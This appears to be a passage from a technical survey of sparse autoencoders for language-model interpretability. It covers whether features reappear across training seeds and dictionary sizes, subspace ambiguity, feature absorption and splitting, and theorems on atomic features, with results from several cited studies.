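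Both scores fell when the SAEs had too few features. SAEs with 80 features, trained on data generated from 800 features, scored 0.75 against the true features and 0.60 against each other. Nobody knows how many features a language model uses, so a low score on real activations could come from either situation. Unmatched features may also share structure that one-to-one matching cannot detect. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that these features lie in subspaces that do return after retraining.

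A match between runs is evidence that a feature does not depend on one random start. It is weaker evidence that the dictionary is unique, because retraining from random starts may miss very different dictionaries that fit equally well. A feature can also return in every run because of structure in the text itself, rather than anything the network has learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show how much structure remains when a transformer's weights are random. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, and tested how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activate each feature.

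In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The difference was larger for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, so the network's input carried no information about which tokens were repeated.

Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few in both early and late layers, whereas in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues argue that average description scores cannot establish that SAEs learn more from trained networks, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

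This weakens one reading of the unmatched features that Paulo and Belrose found. A good description of such a feature shows that it follows a pattern in the text, but the network may not use that pattern. The same is true of features that do return, which can be checked using a randomised copy of the network. If a feature returns just as reliably when SAEs are trained on the copy, its stability comes from the text or the architecture rather than from what the network learned.

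## Features that share a plane or a curved surface

Some features may fail to reappear because the data do not determine their directions. Suppose a language model represents the days of the week as points on a circle in a plane. The data determine the plane and where each point lies in it, but any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as axes. A point with coordinates (3, 4) on one pair of axes has coordinates (5, 0) on a pair turned by about 53 degrees, and both descriptions give the same activation. This is rotational ambiguity in only a small part of the dictionary, with a matrix $T$ that mixes the two features in the plane and leaves all others unchanged.

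Most SAEs allow only nonnegative strengths, so they need at least three directions to cover a plane. With four directions spaced 90 degrees apart, every activation in the plane has an exact code with at most two active features. This remains true if all four are rotated by the same angle, and the average L1 penalty also stays the same if the activations fill the circle evenly. Sparsity favours particular directions only if the activations are unevenly distributed. If they formed seven tight clusters, one for each day of the week, seven directions pointing at the clusters would give codes with a single active feature.

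### How often each feature returns

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. They trained every SAE on the same activations in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. A feature's *reappearance probability* is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

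The average was about 0.75. The study calls a feature *stable* if its probability is at least 0.95 and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05. By these definitions, 52 percent of the features were stable and 10 percent unstable. (Another table in the paper lists 45 and 8 percent for the same layer and dictionary size.)

Unstable features fired on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features. Unstable features mostly responded to the surface form of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable features more often responded to phrases and constructions, such as "no longer". GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88 percent accuracy from written descriptions alone.

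Unstable features, which other runs fail to reproduce, matter little on average. The researchers switched off random samples of stable and unstable features, with four unstable features for every stable one. Unstable features are active less often, but their larger number more than made up for this. Switching them off still made the reconstruction only slightly worse and had a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions, while switching off a quarter as many stable features did much more damage.

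More training did not eliminate them. The unstable share fell as the training data grew from 10 million tokens, then levelled off near 8 percent at 10 billion. The design of the SAE had a larger effect:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
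| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. The ReLU result agrees with what Paulo and Belrose found on GPT-2 and conflicts with the ranking by Song and colleagues, but the ReLU SAE also reconstructed the activations least accurately. The share of unstable features also varied widely between networks. It was 0.5 percent at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B and 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 65,536 features.

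As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stability disappeared. So most stable features in GPT-2 depend on what the network has learned.

### The region that unstable features share

Individual unstable features rarely reappear in other runs, but in every run the unstable features point into similar parts of the activation space. The subspace that best fitted the unstable directions of one SAE fitted those of another almost as well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about equally well on others.

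This shared region is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions substantially uses, was 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. Stable features had an effective rank of about 620. A random subspace of 450 dimensions captures 59 percent of the squared length of an average direction, so two runs would overlap considerably by chance. The study describes no baseline for chance overlap in the real model.

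In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) made this comparison for a different group of features, those most aligned with the direction of greatest variance. On a scale where 1 means the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the other, agreement between runs was 0.68 in GPT-2, where chance would give 0.59, and 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B, where chance would give 0.04. The overlap exceeds chance in both models, but most of the overlap in GPT-2 is what large random subspaces would give. A shared region of several hundred dimensions is also very different from a plane that belongs to one concept.

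### A plane with known components

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on synthetic data with 100 underlying components in 32 dimensions. Eighty components had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight components, all at strength 1. The researchers trained TopK SAEs from several seeds. Features for the 80 generic components reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true directions. Features for the 20 in the plane reappeared with probability about 0.25 and matched poorly, but the subspaces they spanned still agreed between seeds clearly more than expected by chance.

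Rotation within the plane probably does not explain a figure as low as 0.25. If each run had four directions in the plane, spaced 90 degrees apart, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them, giving a similarity of at least 0.707, which is enough to count as a match. Many of the learned features must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane, or else the runs covered it very unevenly. Features that cover a plane can also turn by up to 45 degrees between runs and still count as stable, so some of the stable features of GPT-2 may have turned in this way.

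The 20 components were not ambiguous in these data either, because each one always has the same strength and so they form 20 distinct points in the plane. The researchers selected activations with exactly one active unstable feature, subtracted the contributions of all the other features, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the true components much better than the SAE's own features did, though this procedure requires knowing the number of components in advance. When the researchers put the improved directions into the SAE and retrained its encoder, the reconstruction did not improve. The loss therefore did not favour the improved directions, even though the data contained the information needed to find them.

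Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that ambiguity within a shared subspace can produce unstable features, but say they have not shown that it produces all the unstable features in real models. They also point out that the size and membership of the two groups depend on the chosen thresholds.

### Perfect dictionaries for a single line

Sparse codes can be ambiguous even when the data vary in only one dimension. Delisle and Tan prove that if all activations lie on one line through the origin, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them perfectly. The proof needs at least three dimensions, four features and $k = 2$.

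Let $v$ be the unit vector along the line, $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it, and $\theta$ any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The dictionary contains

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\; v + \sin\theta\; u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\; v - \sin\theta\; u$$

and their opposites, $-d_+$ and $-d_-$. For an activation $a v$ with positive $a$, the encoder gives $d_+$ and $d_-$ the same strength, and their sideways parts cancel:

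$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-) = a\,v$$

If $a$ is negative, the two opposite directions do the same job.

For example, take $v = (1, 0, 0)$, $\theta = 60°$ and the activation (2, 0, 0). One SAE could use the directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each with strength 2. Another could use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), also with strength 2. Each direction in the first pair has a similarity of only 0.25 to each direction in the second, yet both SAEs are perfect. The two pairs span planes that share only the line along $v$, so finding that line requires intersecting the planes, as in Manne's method for chromatograms.

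A single feature along $v$ with a strength of 2 would also give a perfect reconstruction. Its L1 penalty would be lower, because the pairs have a total strength of 4, but the TopK loss would be the same.

Language models come close to this situation. A few tokens have extremely large values in a few coordinates, called *massive activations*. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. They ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they removed each one. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing one of these features does so much damage because, as in the construction, the sideways part of its partner no longer cancels.

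Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that returned from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent. This is good evidence that the missing preference in the TopK loss causes the problem.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that unstable features matter little, but the features that jointly reconstruct the dominant direction make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation. Preprocessing may also have contributed to the apparent conflict, because Gerasimov and colleagues divided the activations by their standard deviation as well as subtracting the mean.

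The dominant direction explains only a small part of overall seed dependence. When Delisle and Tan removed it from the training data, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top-50 features returned in the affected models, but the share of all features in the dictionary that returned stayed between 44 and 68 percent across all ten models.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts whose values vary continuously. Each such concept traces a curve or surface in activation space, which they call a *manifold*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours form a bowl with dimensions for hue and lightness. Moving an activation gradually between two points on a manifold, such as Wednesday and Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the geometry affects what the model does.

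An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features spans the subspace that contains the manifold.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own patch, and features for different patches rarely fire together.
- **Dilution:** many features with overlapping patches share the work, and no small group is enough.

On synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four features were active per input. The researchers trained five SAE designs on Llama and counted the features each needed to reconstruct a manifold. The count was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace, which indicates dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one feature fires at the cold end and another at the hot end.

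Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why retrained SAEs differ, since many sets of patches can cover the same surface equally well. This is plausible, but their main experiments vary the SAE's design and sparsity and do not compare seeds. They also prove that features can capture a manifold's subspace of dimension $k$ if no two directions in the dictionary have a similarity of $1/(2k-1)$ or more. For a plane ($k=2$), the limit is 1/3. If two directions in the plane are perpendicular, any third direction in it has an absolute similarity of at least 0.707 to one of them, so the theorem does not apply to the crowded dictionaries that real SAEs learn.

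An L1 penalty can lead training to produce many features for one manifold. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the penalty makes the compact solution unstable. If a component varies evenly in all directions of its subspace and the dictionary has a spare feature, turning that feature toward a diagonal between the basis directions lowers the loss. For example, on a circle of radius 1 with nonnegative codes and exact reconstruction, the average L1 penalty falls from 1.27 with four evenly spaced directions to 1.05 with eight and 1.02 with twelve.

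In the extreme case, an SAE may use only one feature per component. To reconstruct every point to within 10 percent, it then needs 32 directions for a circle and at least 400 for a sphere. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this number grows exponentially with the component's dimension. This lower bound no longer applies once the SAE may activate as many features as the component has dimensions, so it does not force a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ to split a low-dimensional component.

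### Blocks in place of single directions

If only the subspace is identifiable, one response is to learn subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi propose a subspace-aware SAE that divides its features into blocks of a fixed size. For each activation, it keeps the blocks whose codes have the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. Codes within a block can be positive or negative. The loss discourages each block from using extra dimensions by penalising the sum of the singular values of the map from the activation to the block's reconstruction.

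They prove a uniqueness theorem for this loss. It assumes a single component that varies evenly over a sphere, one active block at a time, a large enough block and a small enough penalty. Every best solution then uses a single block that spans exactly the component's subspace. These solutions differ only in the block's position in the list and in a rotation inside the block. The theorem doesn't cover several components at once. For that case, they cite conditions under which one can find the active blocks if the subspaces are already known.

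In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained three related designs, mostly on vision models. In a synthetic test with known manifolds, the block that best matched each manifold explained 93 to 97 percent of its variance, compared with about 53 percent for a TopK SAE. Earlier researchers had found many neurons and SAE features in the image model InceptionV1 that each detect curves at certain angles, and a single block covered all of those angles.

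These results support the view that the subspace is the better unit for some concepts. They do not show that it is the right unit for the unstable features of GPT-2, most of which detect fragments of words and have no obvious continuous variable behind them. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design makes assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these assumptions affect what the SAE can detect. A block-sparse dictionary will return blocks even where the network uses single directions.

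Blocks are also harder to interpret. An ordinary feature has one strength, and a description of when it fires covers most of what it represents. A block has a length, which shows how strongly the concept is present, and a position, which shows which version of the concept it is. The axes for that position are arbitrary. Fel and colleagues choose them afterwards by principal component analysis, which puts the direction of greatest variance first, but this does not determine the axes of an evenly filled circle, where all directions have the same variance. Distances and angles between points do not depend on the axes, so a researcher can still establish that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. But finding out what the regions of a block mean takes more work than labelling a feature, and Dalili and Mahdavi say their analysis often relies on manual inspection.

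### Whether the blocks themselves are unique

Researchers also have to choose the block size. Reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so it can't be the only criterion. Fel and colleagues use description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because there are fewer active units to identify. Identifying 64 active features out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits, while identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192, each with four directions, takes about 164. But larger blocks need more numbers per active block. For the image model DINOv3, the total was lowest with two to four dimensions per block. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, they used about three on average. This supports a typical size, but individual concepts may need more or fewer dimensions.

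Choosing a good block size doesn't settle which directions belong together. In GPT-2, one block that Dalili and Mahdavi learned has six directions and responds to days, months, years and seasons. Earlier work on ordinary SAEs had found separate clusters for days, months and years, with 35 features in total. The block could represent one concept of calendar time or several concepts grouped together.

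Such mergers may lower the loss. The inequality behind the uniqueness theorem also implies that, when only one block is active at a time, merging two components that never occur together into a block with room for both cannot raise the loss. It usually lowers the loss when their subspaces are not perpendicular. Suppose two components have one direction each, 60 degrees apart, and each is active alone on half of the inputs with strength 1. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the lowest possible loss is 0.360 with separate blocks and 0.347 with a shared one. If the directions were perpendicular, the two losses would be equal. Real SAEs activate many blocks at once, so this calculation only suggests a reason for the mixed block.

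If block A is active on every input where block B is active, the argument about supports from the chemists' problem applies to whole blocks. B's subspace can tilt toward A's, and A's codes can be adjusted to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or activating more blocks. Grouping directions into blocks therefore removes the arbitrary choice of axes within a component, but it does not uniquely determine B's subspace in this case.

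## Nested features and the effect of dictionary size

The freedom to tilt one block toward another also exists between single features. It affects *nested features*, pairs in which one feature is active only when the other is. For example, a feature for Labradors might be active only when a feature for dogs is. How an SAE treats such pairs largely determines whether enlarging its dictionary adds rarer features while keeping the old ones, or splits the old ones.

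### Exchanging part of one feature for another

The chemists' rule that one support must not contain another comes from an exchange between two components. For features with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ and strengths $z_i$ and $z_j$, the same exchange is

$$z_i\,d_i + z_j\,d_j = z_i\,(d_i + e\,d_j) + (z_j - e\,z_i)\,d_j$$

A positive $e$ lowers the strength of $j$ wherever $i$ is active, so $j$ must already be active there to stay nonnegative. A negative $e$ raises the strength of $j$, which never violates nonnegativity but makes $j$ active on every input where $i$ is. This makes the code less sparse unless $j$ was already active on those inputs.

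For most pairs, nonnegativity therefore rules out positive exchanges and sparsity rules out negative ones. But if $i$ is nested in $j$, some exchanges of both signs remain possible.

Suppose dogs have the direction (1, 0), being a Labrador adds (0, 1), and all strengths are 1. A Labrador then produces the activation (1, 1) and any other dog produces (1, 0). The table shows four exchanges. The L1 penalty is calculated for directions of length one.

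| $e$ | Labrador direction, before rescaling | Strength of the dog feature on a Labrador | Active features on a Labrador | L1 penalty on a Labrador |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.62 |
| 0 (true) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

Two features are active on Labradors for every $e$ below 1. At $e = 1$ the dog feature stops firing on them, and the count drops to one. The L1 penalty keeps falling as $e$ increases to 1, so it favours $e = 1$ even more clearly.

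One active feature can replace two without error only because the two strengths always have the same ratio. If the dog strength varied between 0.8 and 1.2 on Labradors, using the direction (1, 1) alone would leave an error of up to about a tenth of the activation's length. An SAE limited to a few active features might still use that direction alone despite the error.

### Absorption and splitting

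Researchers call the outcome in the last row *feature absorption*. The standard example is a feature for words that start with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", because the feature for "short" makes that contribution instead. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how researchers measure absorption. They train a classifier to read a word's first letter from the activation, and find the SAE features that normally indicate that letter. Then they look for words on which those features fail but the classifier succeeds. They count a case as absorption if another active feature points in nearly the same direction as the classifier and contributes enough to the classifier's answer.

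*Feature splitting* occurs when several narrower features in a larger SAE replace a broad feature in a smaller one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a case where the narrow features hardly overlap and together cover the broad feature's inputs. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

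The opposite can happen too, with the parent surviving and the children disappearing. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays. Let $k$ children of one family be active at once, let each differ from the family's shared direction by a residual of size $\alpha$, and let every active feature cost $\lambda$. Coding the children separately costs $k\lambda$, while the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared direction is cheaper when

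$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2\,k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.31 for five. Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, so the word can mean losing the parent in one paper and losing the children in another.

### What an L1 penalty does to a hierarchy

The conditions that Dorrell derived for L1 dictionary learning rule out nested features at any optimum. For features $i$ and $j$ at an angle $\theta$, the pairwise condition is

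$$\min_{z_j=0}\,\frac{z_i}{\bar z_i} \;\le\; 1-\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{z_j=0}\,\frac{z_i}{\bar z_i}$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the average strength of $i$ over all inputs, and the minimum and maximum cover the inputs on which $j$ is off.

Let $i$ be the Labrador feature and $j$ the dog feature. Whenever the dog feature is off, the Labrador feature is off too, so both bounds are zero. The condition then holds only if the two directions are identical. This is because raising $e$ slightly in the exchange lowers the dog feature's contribution to the penalty by an amount proportional to 1, but raises the Labrador feature's contribution by an amount proportional to only $\cos\theta$.

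Splitting and absorption both remove the instability by making the features mutually exclusive. After absorption, the dog feature in effect means "a dog other than a Labrador", so absorption is a kind of splitting in which one category is "none of the others". Dorrell proves that a set of mutually exclusive features meets the condition if their directions are perpendicular and some inputs activate none of them. If at least about half of all inputs activate none of them, the features meet the condition whatever the angles between their directions.

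A small dictionary might have a dog feature but no Labrador feature. A second condition, which relates features to reconstruction errors, then tilts the dictionary's dog direction toward the Labrador direction, even if the two are perpendicular in the network. So the direction of a broad feature depends partly on which narrow features the dictionary leaves out.

Features split further in larger dictionaries. Suppose two perpendicular features reconstruct an activation with strengths 3 and 4. The L1 penalty adds the strengths, giving 7. A new feature that points in the direction of the activation can reconstruct it with a strength of 5, which lowers the penalty to 5. With enough features, an L1 optimum therefore activates at most one feature per input. Inputs share a feature only if they lie on the same ray from the SAE's bias vector, and inputs close enough to that vector activate none.

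In this limit, the dictionary is little more than a list of the directions in the data. Trained SAEs have much smaller dictionaries, but an L1 penalty pushes them toward such a list regardless of what the network computes. A split "base64" feature is therefore no evidence that the network lacks a general representation of base64.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 features, trained with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 Small at layer 8. About 3,700 features were active on more than 0.5 percent of the test tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these features violated the condition.

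Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers. There were 22 violating pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, all strictly nested, but none at the neighbouring layers 7 and 9. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs had the same parent, a feature that fires early in a passage. At layer 8 this feature fires on 6 to 38 percent of tokens at each of the first 40 positions, but at layer 6 it fires on all of them, so every other feature that fires only early in a passage is nested in it.

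Changing the text had a similar effect. Other English collections produced no violating pairs, but French, German and computer code did. In one pair from the French text, the parent is a feature that responds to foreign words such as "résumé" in English text. It fires so widely in French that the child, a feature for "as" and "like", never fires without it. The two rarely fire together in English, so this hierarchy comes from applying the SAE to unfamiliar text.

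This test is easy to pass, however. A feature that fires on 1 percent of tokens, always at the same strength, reaches 100 times its average strength whenever it fires, while $1 - \cos\theta$ never exceeds 2. One weak activation without the parent is enough to satisfy the upper bound. The result on English text is consistent with the prediction that L1 training eliminates strict nesting, but the test would not detect a feature that fires with its parent 99 percent of the time.

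### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from one SAE to another, a method they call *SAE stitching*. They used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. For each feature in a larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in a smaller one.

If the similarity is below 0.7, they call the feature *novel*. Adding a novel feature to the smaller SAE usually improves its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was missing some information. If the similarity is higher, adding the feature usually makes the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE now represents the same information twice. The feature has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead.

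Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding these novel features to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288 by adding novel features and then swapping the others, and each step lowered the error on average.

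Retraining alone would not produce so many unmatched features, because 94 percent of features had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7 between SAEs of the same size. The method also worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but with a threshold of 0.4, so no single threshold separates new features from old ones in every model.

These results show that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, which is unsurprising for a dictionary of 768 features. The problem persisted at the largest sizes, where the mean squared error still fell from 1.21 with 49,152 features to 1.14 with 98,304.

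### Features that break down into other features

Some features in the larger SAEs closely resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that each combines those smaller-SAE features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A blue square activates two features, "blue" and "square", in a dictionary of six features, but only one in a dictionary of nine that has a feature for each coloured shape. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations even though colour and shape are independent, so nesting is not the only cause of narrow features.

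To look for such combinations, they trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the feature directions of another SAE. They applied it to the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test such decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the matching feature from five candidates. The model chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 features, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

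This is good evidence that the directions in a large SAE share components, but weaker evidence that the features have no content of their own. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance of the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. Absorption would produce the same pattern, because an absorbed child's direction contains its parent's. In the dog example, a meta-SAE could split (1, 1) into "dog" and "Labrador", and "Labrador" would still be a component that the network uses.

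### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues work out what SAEs should find if *atomic features* exist. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ of $M$ features, with nonnegative strengths, and that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property.

Their first theorem compares this dictionary with a rival that has $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active at once, and satisfies the same property. They call the rival *efficient* if it meets at least one of these conditions:

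- it has the same size and the same limit on active features ($m = M$ and $k = K$);
- it needs fewer active features ($k < K$), whatever its size;
- it is smaller and needs less than twice as many active features ($m < M$ and $k < 2K$).

If the data are rich enough, no efficient dictionary other than the atomic one can reproduce all the activations. For example, if there are five atomic features and two are active at a time, any dictionary of four features would need all four on some inputs. The classical uniqueness theorems cover only the condition that the data are rich enough.

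"Rich enough" means that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with strengths so varied that no finite set of smaller subspaces contains them. In the coloured shapes example, if the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary separately, the activations for blue squares spread over part of a plane, but a single "blue square" feature can only produce points on a ray. If both strengths are always 1, the nine-feature dictionary is exact and the theorem does not apply. Whether combined features can replace atomic ones therefore depends on how much strengths vary in real networks.

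The restricted isometry condition on the rival dictionary also matters, because a TopK loss does not exclude the earlier dictionary with 20 features. The condition excludes it because six of its directions lie in the three-dimensional space of features 1, 2 and 3, so any four of those six are linearly dependent.

**The recovery principle.** Real SAEs probably have fewer features than the network, so a second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small. It assumes that the SAE uses the correct $K$ and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features except the $m$ most common. The SAE recovers feature $i$ whenever

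$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the SAE recovers more of the common features and keeps those it already had.

The proof first shows that for each well-reconstructed group of atomic features, some group of learned features spans nearly the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces then isolates single directions, as in Manne's theorem on chromatograms.

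The guarantee covers few features. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number covered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size $m$. For a dictionary of 4,096, that would be 64 features if the constant factor were 1. SAEs recovered a much larger share of features in simulations.

A third theorem covers families of one parent feature and two child features, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary then has a feature for each of the three, and each fires on nearly the right inputs. The theorem gives no guarantee about their directions, because exchanges between parent and child can change the directions without changing when either feature fires.

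### How a parent can disappear and return

Peng and colleagues illustrate the effect of dictionary size with three atomic features, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every pet is a cat or a dog. If the three directions are perpendicular and all strengths are 1, the best dictionaries are as follows.

| Features available | Learned directions, before rescaling | Active per input | Squared error | L1 penalty | Does one feature fire on all pets? |
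|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 | yes |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | no |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | yes |

The general feature is lost in the medium dictionary and can return in the large one. Peng and colleagues call this *mesoscale feature splitting*. In this simplified case, nothing makes the general feature return, because two features already give a perfect reconstruction with fewer active at once. The third feature reduces the error only if the strengths of parent and child vary separately, as the third theorem assumes, and the SAE can activate both.

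They found this pattern for words that start with the letter A. At each dictionary size, they chose the SAE feature that best detected these words and measured how often it fired on four groups of them.

| Features in the SAE | Active per input | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

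At the middle size, separate features covered "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions contained some of the general "a" direction.

The largest SAE also had four times as many active features per input. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active features too, the dip disappeared. They infer that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. This supports their account of why parents disappear, but it also means the parent's return does not show that size alone brought it back.

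### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues ran their main tests on two *embedding models*, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million vectors from each model.

A direction is *persistent* if it has a one-to-one match with similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. At 4,096 features, 73 percent of Gemini's directions and 69 percent of Nemotron's were persistent. The table compares persistence for Gemini with the share of features that matched when the same SAE was retrained from another seed.

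| Features | Matched after retraining at the same size | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

At 32,768 features, retraining the dictionary at the same size lost nearly half of the features, and enlarging it lost only a few more. Splitting is therefore not the main source of instability at that size. Common features persisted more often, and the recovery principle would explain many of the losses as rare features that the SAE has not yet learned reliably.

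The similarity threshold of 0.7 is low enough that a feature could split and still count as persistent. In the example with pets, the blended direction "pet + cat" has a similarity of 0.71 to "pet". A second comparison avoids this problem by correlating the features' strengths across all texts. With a correlation threshold of 0.7, 60 percent of the Gemini features and 66 percent of the Nemotron features at size 4,096 were persistent, so most of the persistence is not an artefact of comparing directions.

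Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five different mixtures of text. Between 26 and 59 percent of the SAE directions matched across pairs of mixtures. For principal component analysis, the share was mostly zero and never above 15 percent. This suggests that similarity between the mixtures is not enough to explain the shared SAE features.

For hierarchies, they used labelled collections of word prefixes, cities and species. They chose the best single feature for each category on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The average F1 score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 features for every level of every hierarchy. Large SAEs therefore had good features for both letters and two-letter prefixes, and for both continents and countries.

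They also searched the largest Gemini SAE for parent and child features without using labels, and found 114,762 pairs. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. A parent had to fire on roughly 70 percent or more of the texts that activated the child, and at least five times as often on those texts as it does on average. Many of these pairs would pass Dorrell's test, which excludes only strict nesting, so they do not contradict the GPT-2 result.

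Two features can fire together without one concept containing the other. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example of an unrelated feature that passes the usual test for being a child because the supposed parent is weakly active on the same inputs. Very common features also tend to look like parents of many others. Requiring the fivefold increase guards against the second problem but not the first.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

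Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a parent and its child, while Peng and colleagues prove that a large one should contain features that fire like each of them. Their different objectives explain most of this disagreement. An L1 penalty includes the strength of the parent every time the child fires, and the SAE can always reduce the penalty by moving part of the parent into the child. A TopK SAE has no penalty for the parent as long as at most $k$ features are active. For such an SAE, every solution in the table of exchanges with $e$ below 1 is equally good.

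When $k$ is too small, TopK SAEs split features much as L1 SAEs do, because absorbing the parent frees a place in the code for another feature, which lowers the reconstruction error. The experiment with the letter A shows this. In both accounts, pressure for sparsity causes splitting, but they differ on whether a researcher can remove that pressure. Removing it would require a vanishingly small penalty in an L1 SAE, whereas a TopK SAE only needs a large enough $k$.

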